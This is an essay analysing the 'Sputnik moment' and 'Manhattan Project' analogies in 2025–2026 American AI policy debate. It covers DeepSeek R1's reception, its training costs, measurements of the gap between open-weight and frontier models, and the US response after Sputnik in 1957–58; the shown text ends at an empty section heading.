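# The Sputnik and Manhattan Project analogies in 2025 AI policy

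## The two historical events and how an analogy becomes a policy argument

In 2025, Americans debating artificial intelligence (AI) often made two comparisons with the mid-twentieth century. One likened a Chinese AI model to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957. The other likened a proposed government effort to build very advanced AI to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. People who drew these comparisons were usually arguing for a policy, such as more public money, fewer rules for AI companies or tighter limits on trade with China.

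The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. It was a sphere 58 centimetres across, weighed about 84 kilograms, and circled the Earth every 96 minutes with a one-watt radio transmitter that lasted 22 days. The satellite did very little, but it frightened Americans and their allies, who inferred that a country able to put it in orbit had overtaken them in technology. Their alarm, known as the "Sputnik crisis", led to the creation of the civilian space agency NASA and to the Space Race. U-2 spy flights had already given the US government evidence that it held the advantage in nuclear capability, but belief in a Soviet lead in missiles, the "missile gap", still spread.

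The Manhattan Project was a secret research and construction programme that the US Army Corps of Engineers ran from 1942 to 1946 under Major General Leslie Groves, with Britain and Canada as partners. The United States started it partly out of fear that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb first. The project employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak and cost nearly $2 billion at the time. Over 90 percent of that money was spent on building factories and producing fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that make a bomb explode, and the rest on developing and making the weapons. In August 1945 the United States dropped one bomb on Hiroshima and another on Nagasaki.

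Researchers had compared AI with the Manhattan Project for years. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) asked in its subtitle how anyone could tell when human-level AI is a "Manhattan Project" away. The comparison reached the US Congress in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program". Sputnik entered the debate in January 2025, when the investor Marc Andreessen called R1, a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, "AI's Sputnik moment".

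### The AI terms

The commission wanted its programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all intellectual tasks. Definitions vary, which matters once somebody proposes AGI as the goal of a state programme. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI, uses the term loosely for AI with human-level cognitive abilities. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at virtually every intellectual task.

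A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change as newer ones appear. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines "frontier AI" similarly, by capability alone. Some researchers use the term only for highly capable models that might also be able to cause severe harm to public safety.

R1 was an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and run it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that people who download such a model can modify it without restriction. Journalists often call these models "open source", but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that most of their developers don't share the training data or the training process.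 A developer can release a closed model's parameters later, but nobody can recall them once others have copies.

Export controls are legal limits on selling certain goods or technology abroad. In this debate the phrase nearly always means American limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. Advocates of these controls often compare chips to uranium, as the scarce physical input that a government can withhold. Hatz finds that even work favouring chip controls acknowledges that the comparison is incomplete, because nothing in the nuclear world corresponds to publishing a finished model's weights for anyone to copy.

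### Sputnik, Manhattan, Apollo and arms race

Writers on AI policy often conflate these four comparisons, but they are different kinds of claims, and a person can accept one and reject the rest.

A Sputnik moment is a rival's visible technical success that shocks a country into thinking it has fallen behind and must respond. The phrase doesn't specify the response, and before anyone applied it to DeepSeek, it had been linked to both an American spending programme and a Chinese industrial strategy. President Obama told Congress in January 2011 that "this is our generation's Sputnik moment" and asked for spending on biomedical research, information technology and clean energy, though no single foreign achievement had caused a public scare. AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and China's Ke Jie in 2017. In July 2017, the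 Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later described AlphaGo's victories as China's Sputnik moment.

The Manhattan Project, by contrast, was one response to a feared rival. It was a secret, state-run military crash programme with a single technical goal. Someone who saw R1 as a shock could still prefer better schools, tighter chip controls or more open research to such a programme.

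Apollo, the American programme that landed people on the Moon in July 1969, was a state crash programme with a single goal, like the Manhattan Project. But NASA ran it as a civilian agency, and President Kennedy had publicly announced its aim in 1961. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) names Manhattan and Apollo as the two salient precedents for a US national AI project. The choice between them matters because, the paper warns, China might join the race or threaten sabotage if a project looks like an effort to build powerful weapons. A rival has less reason to see a public, civilian programme that way, although the rockets of the Space Race were obviously related to military missiles.

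In an arms race, each rival keeps building weapons because the other does, with no set start or end. Popular writing applies the term freely to AI. Hatz finds that scholars mostly reject it for AI competition as a whole, because an arms race concerns weapons and AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. They accept that an arms race could develop over military uses of AI. Many prefer "technology race" for the wider contest, and at least one study in Hatz's review instead uses the Space Race to explain competition over prestige. That study is closer to the Sputnik analogy than to the Manhattan Project one, because a country can lose prestige to a rival's satellite without becoming less safe.

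### The form of the argument

Behind each of these comparisons, when somebody uses it to recommend a policy, stands an argument of a standard shape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives it in three steps:

1. The source case resembles the target case in certain known respects.
2. The source case has some further feature.
3. Therefore the target case has that feature too, or one like it.

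An analogy compares a past event, the source case, with a present situation, the target case. In the Manhattan comparison, the source is the United States in 1942 and the target is the United States in the mid-2020s. People who make the comparison point to shared features such as a hostile rival and a technology of great military importance. They add that a concentrated state programme got the country to the atomic bomb first, and conclude that a similar programme would get it to AGI first.

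An argument from analogy gives its conclusion some support but never proves it, and how much support it gives depends partly on how strong the conclusion is. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid listed ways in which the other planets resemble the Earth (they orbit the sun, they turn on an axis, several have moons) and concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think they might hold living creatures. John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected the argument because so much that might matter about the planets was unknown. Susan Stebbing, a twentieth-century logician, thought it was fair enough because Reid had concluded so little. Similarly, the same likenesses between 1957 and 2025 might support the conclusion that Chinese companies deserve to be taken seriously, but not the conclusion that the United States should drop its safety rules.

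Counting similarities is not enough to justify an analogy either. In an example the encyclopedia takes from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, "has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour flock together, but that is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so. The similarities must be relevant. The philosopher Mary Hesse tried to define relevance by requiring that the shared features be causally connected, in the source case, to the feature being carried over, and that the target not lack anything essential to that connection. Under Hesse's rule, someone who points out that 1942 and 2025 both had a rival power and brilliant physicists must also show that these things, together with any other features 2025 shares with 1942, are why the bomb programme succeeded.

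Hesse's rule is probably too strict for science. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity and guessed a thirteenth, that metal points would attract it, without knowing of any causal link. But Franklin could test his guess, and wrote "Let the experiment be made." A government deciding on a crash programme costing many billions has no similarly cheap test, so getting the causes right beforehand matters more.

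However, surface differences, such as a satellite being made of metal and a language model of numbers, are a poor objection to an analogy. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements themselves are alike. The useful comparison is between relations, such as how a rival's public success related to its actual strength in each case.

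### Describing, alarming, prescribing

How similar the two cases must be depends on what the speaker is using the analogy for. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong listed six uses, which Mumford (2015) quotes in full in *Parallels, prescience and the past*. Analogies help policymakers define a situation, assess the stakes, prescribe a response, predict whether an option will succeed, judge whether it is morally right, and warn of its dangers. More roughly, people use analogies to describe, alarm or prescribe.

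An analogy can describe a situation or raise alarm without fitting closely. Hatz's central finding is that much of the scholarly work comparing AI with nuclear technology supplies concepts, cautions or bold ideas, none of which needs the close similarity required to copy a policy. For example, one study in Hatz's review looks at the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. It attributes the Soviet Union's rejection of the plan to a suspicion that it would lock in American dominance, and warns that AI proposals which fix one country's lead in place will look no fairer to rivals. That caution holds despite nearly all the technical differences between uranium and software, but those differences would undermine a proposal to copy the plan's mechanisms.

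Using an analogy to prescribe a policy requires a close match in the features that made the original policy work. Speakers go wrong when they use an analogy to describe a situation and then treat the description as enough to justify a policy. Mumford's main example comes from after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when President Bush called terrorists the heirs of fascism and immediately concluded that, like all fascists, they could not be appeased and must be defeated. Nobody had shown that what defeated Nazi Germany, a state with an army and a territory, would defeat a terrorist network. Mumford would add a seventh item to Khong's list, which is that analogies supply rationales for positions people already hold on ideological grounds. Such a motive is a reason to be suspicious of an analogy, but the analogy may still be good, and the only way to find out is to check it.

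### A test for historical analogies

The historian Ernest May thought that policymakers usually use history badly, seizing on the first analogy that comes to mind without asking how it might mislead them. He and the political scientist Richard Neustadt proposed simple remedies in *Thinking in Time* (1986). According to *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato 2024), the main remedy is for officials to write down what they know, what is unclear and what they presume before they debate what to do. When an analogy comes up, they should list its similarities and differences. The *Applied History Manifesto*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes May's version, which fits on a single sheet of paper. The analogy goes at the top, and a line down the middle separates a column headed "similar" from one headed "different". Anyone who cannot find at least three entries for each column should consult a historian.

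Neustadt and May's model of good practice was the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Kennedy's advisers dropped comparisons with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade as uninstructive but kept the one with Pearl Harbor, which helped persuade Kennedy against a sudden air strike on Cuba. The two situations had little in common, but they shared the one feature that mattered to the decision, a surprise attack, which this time the United States would have launched. A list of three likenesses and three differences should therefore be used to prompt thought, not to score the analogy.

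Two columns also leave out a check on the source case itself, which both AI analogies need. The political scientist Robert Jervis observed that people attend more to what happened than to why it happened. With a famous event, they may also be wrong about what happened. The Munich agreement of 1938, which let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, has stood for the folly of appeasement in so many later debates that one scholar whom Mumford cites calls it a myth rather than an analogy. Sputnik and the Manhattan Project are about as famous as Munich, so people may misremember them too.

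That makes three lists for each comparison: the likenesses, the differences, and what the historical case shows. The last is the hardest to fill in, because nobody can observe the 1940s without the Manhattan Project or the 1960s without Sputnik, and a single success is weak evidence that the method caused it. For such cases, Neustadt and May also asked what new evidence would change a presumption, a question Donato recommends too. In a Sputnik moment, the presumption to test is that the rival has drawn level or gone ahead.

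## What it meant to call DeepSeek R1 a Sputnik moment

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. This helps most with mathematics, programming and other work where a computer can check the result. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had released a preview of its own reasoning model, o1, the previous September. DeepSeek's paper on R1 reported that R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics exam for talented American school pupils, compared with 79.2 percent for o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, o1 led by 75.7 percent to 71.5, and the two models were almost equal at competitive programming.

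Unlike o1, R1 was an open-weight model, so people could run it themselves. DeepSeek also charged far less to run it than OpenAI charged for o1. *Open-weight models*, a running collection of studies by the American research group Epoch AI, describes R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

Many journalists wrote that DeepSeek had built R1 for less than $6 million. The number comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the general-purpose model that it released in December 2024 and then developed into R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip use by an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour to get $5.576 million. This sum covers the final training of V3. DeepSeek stated that it excludes earlier research and experiments, and it also leaves out salaries and the price of buying the chips. The further training that turned V3 into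 R1 isn't included either, but DeepSeek put its cost at only $294,000 in a September 2025 paper.

People then compared the cost of this one training run with the entire budgets of American companies. Dario Amodei objected in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from the week after R1's release, that the comparable figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a few tens of millions of dollars. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with DeepSeek. He also cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek owned about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion. He guessed that this was a third to a half of what the major American AI companies had. If so, DeepSeek was efficient but also had a large budget, and the popular story that a few clever engineers had beaten Silicon Valley with very little money was wrong.

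### The post, the shares and the president

R1 attracted little attention outside the industry for several days. Then DeepSeek's free app topped Apple's App Store chart, and on Sunday 26 January Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz has opposed many proposed AI rules, posted: "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment." Hetzner (2025), in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*, reported the remark in *Fortune* the next morning and also suggested that China had caught up and might be about to pull ahead.

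Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent that Monday because investors feared that if good models needed fewer chips, Nvidia would sell fewer. The fall wiped out about $600 billion of the company's value, a single-day record that still stood a year later, according to Siegler's *DeepSought* (2026). The same day, President Trump told Republican members of Congress in Florida that DeepSeek's release "should be a wake-up call for our industries". In a less often quoted part of the speech, he also called cheaper AI a good thing.

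Nvidia's shares recovered most of the loss within a couple of weeks, and it later became the first company worth $5 trillion. Investors were probably wrong to expect efficiency to reduce AI companies' spending. Amodei argued that these companies spend whatever they save through efficiency on training better models, because better models are worth so much to them.

### Four claims in six words

Andreessen's post contains no argument. Anyone who wants to use it as a reason for a policy has to rely on four separate claims:

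1. R1 came as a surprise.
2. R1 showed that China had drawn level with the United States in AI, or moved ahead.
3. The achievement mattered for national power.
4. The United States needed a national response.

A rival that is still behind can surprise a country and can also be dangerous, so neither surprise nor danger shows that the country has fallen behind.

### Was it a surprise?

Nvidia's fall shows that R1 surprised investors, but specialists were much less surprised. Amodei thought the real innovation was V3, released a month earlier, and wrote that Anthropic had taken notice of it then. V3 scored 94.1 on a composite of benchmark scores by the research firm SemiAnalysis, compared with 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was seven months older.

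Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) goes further in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, writing that later analysis suggested anyone could have predicted R1's performance by extending scaling laws, the regular relationships between how much computing goes into training a model and how capable it becomes. Hastings-Woodhouse cites only Amodei's essay for this, so the two works amount to one piece of evidence. The essay's own argument is slightly different and mainly concerns the cost of V3.

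Amodei guessed that better methods were cutting the cost of training a model of any given quality about fourfold each year. The American models closest to V3 were almost a year old, so an equally good new model should have cost three or four times less. Amodei judged V3 to be worse than those models, by enough to roughly halve the expected cost again. V3 should therefore have cost about eight times less than its American counterparts. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, which is in the range Amodei gave for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By these numbers, DeepSeek was on the existing cost trend or slightly behind it.

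Amodei explained R1 itself by pointing to how new the training method was. Developers make a reasoning model by applying reinforcement learning to an ordinary model, which attempts problems while training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. At the start of 2025, companies had spent so little on this stage that raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million produced large gains. Any company with a strong ordinary model, as DeepSeek had, could therefore follow OpenAI quickly.

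Amodei had an interest in playing R1 down, and his essay ends by calling for tighter export controls. *Anthropic CEO: is DeepSeek-R1 a revolution in AI?*, a rebuttal on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, makes that point and also identifies a flaw in the comparison. Anthropic had released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the newer one had the clear lead in coding. If V3 was about as good as the older version, the trend implies only a fourfold saving, without the extra halving, and DeepSeek did somewhat better than expected. With that correction, V3 is a very good piece of engineering but still not a break with the past.

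A measurement made nearly two years later, by someone with no chips policy to defend, supports the same conclusion. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each major open-weight model, on the day its weights were released, with the first publicly available closed model that had scored as well on a common index. R1 was 130 days behind the preview of o1, which OpenAI released on 12 September 2024. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that the American company Meta released in July 2024, had been only 71 days behind its closed equivalent. The stock market had not collapsed after Meta's release, even though Llama was closer to the frontier than R1.

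The novelty was that the company was Chinese. Amodei acknowledged that a Chinese firm had never before been the first to demonstrate an expected fall in costs, and called this "geopolitically significant". In an interview with ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology, he said the mistaken reactions came from people who had not been following the technology closely and began paying attention because the model was Chinese. R1 therefore surprised the public and investors, but not most people who worked in AI.

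### Had China drawn level?

R1 matched o1, the model OpenAI was selling, on many tests. But OpenAI was already testing a much stronger successor, o3, which it had announced in December 2024. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that o3 scored 25 percent on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, compared with 2 percent for o1.

In *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gave two other reasons for rejecting the comparison. DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips and drew on published American research, while Sputnik owed little to American expertise. AI companies also overtake each other repeatedly, so no single release can settle who is ahead, whereas the first satellite could be launched only once. Atalan still thought the gap between American and Chinese AI was narrower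 than Americans had assumed, and warned that the next Chinese breakthrough might deserve to be called a Sputnik moment.

That seems about right for January 2025. A lag of four months is short, and around the same time three other Chinese laboratories announced models that they said could match o1. But Andreessen's phrase suggests that China was level or ahead, which would call for different policies than if it were close behind.

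### Did it matter for national power?

Sputnik mattered strategically because a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead to another continent. R1 had no such direct military significance. It mattered for what it suggested about the future, and on that point the alarm was better founded.

American policymakers assumed that limiting chip sales would hold Chinese developers back, and R1 cast doubt on that. Amodei thought the doubt was misplaced, because the controls had never been meant to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. In Amodei's view, R1 showed little except that China had the engineers, and the outcome would depend on whether Chinese companies could also get the millions of chips needed to build AI smarter than almost all humans, which Amodei expected in 2026 or 2027. If they could, both countries would have such systems, and China might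 put more of its effort into military uses. If they could not, the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

The release also deserves to be taken seriously because the model's weights were open. Siegler credits DeepSeek with helping China to secure a lead in open models, which companies in many countries have adopted as cheap alternatives to American models. DeepSeek's own popularity faded fast, however, and a year later its app was outside the top 500 in the American App Store.

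Such models can do harm without being the best in the world. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported a test of GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the browser update reaches users, which gives a skilled attacker time to work out the flaw from the fix. GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 apiece, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. Nobody had shown R1 doing anything comparable. Still, the Firefox result supports the view that Chinese models matter strategically even when they trail the American frontier by months, and on this point the alarm of 2025 looks more justified now than it did then.

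### Did it call for a national response?

Whereas Sputnik led to NASA, Trump's "wake-up call" was for industry, and commentators who agreed that the government should do something disagreed about what.

Atalan and Amodei disagreed most sharply over chips. Atalan inferred from R1 that companies without access to the best chips would find workarounds, and recommended replacing blanket export controls with narrower ones. Amodei inferred that the controls mattered more than ever and wanted them extended to the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that was still legal to sell to China. Both wanted better enforcement against smuggling. Their disagreement stemmed from a factual one about whether scarcity had driven DeepSeek's innovations. Atalan believed that it had. Amodei, relying on the unconfirmed figure of 50,000 chips, believed that DeepSeek did not have much less computing power than its American rivals.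 Calling R1 a "Sputnik moment" does not settle which of them was right.

Others doubted that a special response was necessary. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, another competitor, called the episode "a massive overreaction in the West". Siegler was more sympathetic to the analogy. In 1957 the United States was already close to reaching space, and Sputnik pushed it to get there. R1 similarly made American companies reconsider how much they could achieve through efficiency, without changing their general course. This is a reasonable defence of the phrase, but it leaves little case for a new national programme.

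### A company's achievement or a state's?

The Soviet government launched Sputnik, but it was much less clear whether the Chinese government had anything to do with R1. Writers who interpreted the event made opposite assumptions about whether it did.

Zakaria, a *Washington Post* columnist, argued in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment* that the release was in some ways a much bigger deal than the satellite because a private firm was responsible. Few people in 1957 thought that the Soviet economy as a whole was more advanced than the American one. A state can concentrate its resources on one space programme, but a private company's success, at low cost, in the most important technology of its day is evidence of how advanced the economy around it is. Zakaria admitted not knowing what the model had really cost, how far DeepSeek had used American models to train it, or whether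 the Chinese government had quietly helped. The argument would lose its main support if the government had given a lot of hidden help.

Atalan described the cluster of Chinese releases in January 2025 as "likely to be orchestrated by the Chinese government". His evidence was their timing, just before the Lunar New Year. The entrepreneur Neal Khosla had already made a cruder version of the claim online two days before Andreessen's post, calling DeepSeek a Communist Party "psyop" and accusing it of faking its low costs to make American AI unprofitable.

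Timing is weak evidence of state direction. Companies often hurry to finish work before a long holiday and to announce it before their rivals do. In January 2026 Alibaba and Moonshot AI, two of DeepSeek's Chinese rivals, released new models within the same week, and Siegler thought they were obviously trying to get ahead of DeepSeek's next release. The same commercial motive would explain the cluster of 2025. DeepSeek also had its own source of money in High-Flyer, a hedge fund whose co-founder, Liang Wenfeng, founded DeepSeek. DeepSeek is not independent of the state in the way an American company would be, but that does not mean it was carrying out a state project. Amodei described its researchers as curious people who wanted to make useful technology, and added that they were "beholden to an authoritarian government".

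Some commentators preferred to compare R1 with the Model T, the car that Henry Ford began selling in 1908. Ford didn't invent the car, but made one that ordinary people could afford. On this reading, R1 mattered because it was cheap, and it makes little difference which country it came from or whether anybody in Beijing had approved it. The comparison fits R1's price better than Sputnik does, and it suggests a different worry, losing customers. It fits less well in that Ford dominated its market for years, while DeepSeek soon faced other companies, several of them Chinese, that also offered cheap reasoning models.

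In June 2026, China's official news agency, Xinhua, published a column titled *Beyond the "Sputnik Moment" mindset* (Shao, 2026), which asked Western writers to stop using the phrase. Shao argued that it encourages Americans to treat every Chinese advance as a loss, although the two countries' technology industries depend on each other, and that healthy competition should look more like a track race than a boxing match. The column never mentions DeepSeek, and a note at the end says that the views are the author's own. Shao also quotes Zakaria approvingly on the need for cooperation, without mentioning that Zakaria had declared a Sputnik moment eighteen months earlier.

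*Beyond Sputnik* followed in July 2026 on the website of People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's main newspaper. It proposes replacing "Sputnik moment" with "DeepSeek Moment", meaning a Chinese advance that is cheap and open to everyone. The article calls DeepSeek a startup but gives the company hardly any credit. It traces the spirit of R1 to thousands of years of Chinese thought about harmony and to President Xi Jinping's ideas on sharing technology. The statements it quotes from Xi on those ideas date from 2022 and 2023, so they can't describe R1 in particular. The article's opening list of Chinese breakthroughs also includes hypersonic systems, which are hard to present as benefiting humanity.

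People's Daily and Atalan agree on almost nothing else, but both treat R1 as in some sense the work of China as a nation. Zakaria's argument depends on R1 being the work of a company, and the public evidence favours that view. This weakens the analogy as a justification for a state programme, because on the available evidence there was no Chinese state programme to respond to.

### How the claim has aged

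Researchers have measured the gap between Chinese and American models many times since R1, usually by comparing the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. This is an imperfect substitute for comparing countries, because some open models are American and some Chinese models are closed, but the strongest open-weight models of 2026 have been Chinese.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* reports tests that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, ran in April 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute compared models' hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI did the same in October 2026 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

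| Source | Date | What it compared | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Best open-weight models, general ability | About 3 months on average |
| NIST | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January, general ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
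| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 93 days |

All of these measures show the Chinese models behind, but they differ on how far, partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on benchmarks with private ones. One likely reason is that public questions end up in training data, which inflates a model's scores. The same analysis found that the gap was narrowest around the release of R1, which would mean that Andreessen's claim was closest to true when he made it.

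The trend is uncertain too. AISI found that the cybersecurity gap had shrunk from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. Raschka's figures for general ability rise and fall without a clear trend. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and its successor, K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026. By 3 December that had become 93 days, because a month had passed and K3.1 Pro was still the best open model. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China leads the United States in open-weight models by about three months. All these figures exclude any models American companies have built but not yet released.

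Neither side in the January 2025 argument predicted later developments very well. Amodei thought the period when several companies could make good reasoning models would soon end as reinforcement learning became more expensive, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have all stayed within months of the frontier. The rebuttal on Hugging Face suggested that Chinese models might soon take the lead, but they have not done so.

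The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 caused a second scare. On 20 July, the *South China Morning Post* reported that analysts thought the model could narrow the American lead within weeks (Shen, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, 2026). Three days later, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint test of its hacking ability (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). After R1, CAISI took eight months to publish an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which came out in September 2025. NIST reported that those models also lagged behind the best American ones.

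## What the United States did after Sputnik, and the missile gap

Two governments had test results for Kimi K3 within days of the scare over it, but in October 1957 the US government could not test Soviet rockets and struggled even to find out how many there were. According to David (2020), a Smithsonian curator's study of declassified papers, American intelligence had missed practically every important Soviet breakthrough of the period, including the Sputnik launches and the first tests of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a warhead between continents.

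### Eisenhower's calm

Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, gave a more flattering account at the time. He told President Eisenhower that the launch had been no surprise, according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1957) for 10 October. His analysts had estimated a year earlier that the Soviet Union would be able to launch a satellite any time after November 1957. The estimate was a good forecast of Soviet capability, with a date only about a month too late, but nobody had warned Eisenhower that a launch was imminent.

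Eisenhower had met reporters the day before. According to the transcript, *The President's News Conference* (1957), he told them that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota", and that the Russians had merely "put one small ball in the air". He said the American satellite programme was a scientific project that had never had the top priority given to missiles. Its budget had already grown from $22 million to $110 million, and nobody had ever asked him for money to speed it up. He added that a long-range rocket was not much of a weapon until it could hit a target, and that no outsider knew how accurate the Soviet rockets were. But he conceded that the launch proved the Russians had very powerful rockets, "and that is important".

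He had another reason, which he did not give the reporters. The United States wanted to fly spy satellites over the Soviet Union and worried that other countries would object. On 8 October Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, told Eisenhower that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally", according to NASA's history of its origins. Sputnik had crossed practically every country on Earth and none had protested. Eisenhower asked in response about an American reconnaissance satellite.

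At the council meeting two days later, an official named Arthur Larson asked whether the United States should try to win the next race, perhaps by sending a person into orbit or reaching the Moon. Eisenhower answered that the country could not outdo the Russians in every branch of science. The council kept to the existing satellite plan.

The public did not share his calm. Richard Russell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, said the Russians now had "the ultimate weapon". On 3 November the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 2, whose payload included a dog and weighed about six times as much as the first satellite. According to NASA's history, Eisenhower's greatest error was to overlook the psychological effect of being second, though the popular picture of an idle, golf-playing president is unfair. By April 1958 his popularity had fallen to the lowest point of his presidency.

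### The Gaither report

On 7 November 1957 a panel of outside experts presented Eisenhower with a secret and alarming report on nuclear war. People usually call it the Gaither report, after the panel's first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither. According to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, the National Security Council had ordered the study in April, six months before Sputnik's launch, as part of a review of fallout shelters, although the report seemed to be a response to the launch.

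Congress published the text two decades later, in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976). The panel believed that the Soviet Union had probably overtaken the United States in developing ICBMs and that the danger might become critical in 1959 or early 1960. It proposed raising the planned first force of American ICBMs from 80 to 600. It wanted $19 billion over five years for bombers and missiles, and another $25 billion for air and missile defences and fallout shelters, when the whole defence budget was $38 billion a year. The panel admitted that it had "too few solid facts" about what the Soviet Union could do.

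Part of the alarm was based on a real weakness in American forces rather than on guesses about the Soviet Union. Robert Sprague, who had taken over from Gaither, told Eisenhower privately that on a recent day only a fairly small number of American nuclear bombers could have taken off within the likely warning time. The air force had already started to correct this.

Eisenhower told the National Security Council that the government must neither panic nor become complacent, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957). His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned that if Americans built shelters while the British and French had none, the United States could expect to lose its European allies. Dulles also feared that the country would spend so much on weapons that it lost the economic and political contest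 that was actually taking place with the Soviet Union.

In January 1958 the head of civil defence was still asking for $22.5 billion for shelters, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council*. Eisenhower never adopted the programme. According to the foreword to the 1976 edition, the report led to only a slight immediate rise in defence spending, and Kennedy's administration later obtained money for many of the weapons but not for the shelters.

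### New agencies and an education act

In late 1957 Eisenhower's government moved a committee of scientists into the White House to advise the president directly, according to NASA. On 7 February 1958 the defence secretary, Neil McElroy, set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), now DARPA, to pay for military research that cut across the armed services. Its first subjects were space, missile defence and solid rocket fuel, according to DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise*.

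Eisenhower did not want the military to run all space research, so his administration also proposed a civilian agency. Congress passed the law creating NASA on 16 July 1958, just over three months after receiving the draft, as *Birth of NASA* records. NASA opened on 1 October, taking over 8,000 employees and an annual budget of $100 million from an older government aeronautics research body.

The National Defense Education Act, which became law on 2 September 1958, gave the federal government a much larger role in education. It offered loans to students and paid for better teaching of science, mathematics and modern languages in schools. Federal Education Policy's *National Defense Education Act of 1958* calls it the first major federal move into school curricula since 1917. The law, reproduced in Teaching Legal History's *National Defense Education Act of 1958* (1958), also authorised 1,000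 graduate fellowships in the first year and 1,500 in each of the next three.

Supporters of federal aid to education had wanted something like this for years. The Senate had passed education bills in each of the previous three Congresses, but all of them died in the House of Representatives, according to a Senate history page that STS Infrastructures quotes. On the day Sputnik first orbited, committee clerk Stewart McClure reminded his chairman, Senator Lister Hill, of this and suggested presenting the next bill as a defence measure. Hill and his co-author put "Defense" in its name, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. The shelter study was also older than Sputnik. In both cases, people used Sputnik to advance a proposal they already had, whether or not it had much to do with satellites.

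### The missile gap in numbers

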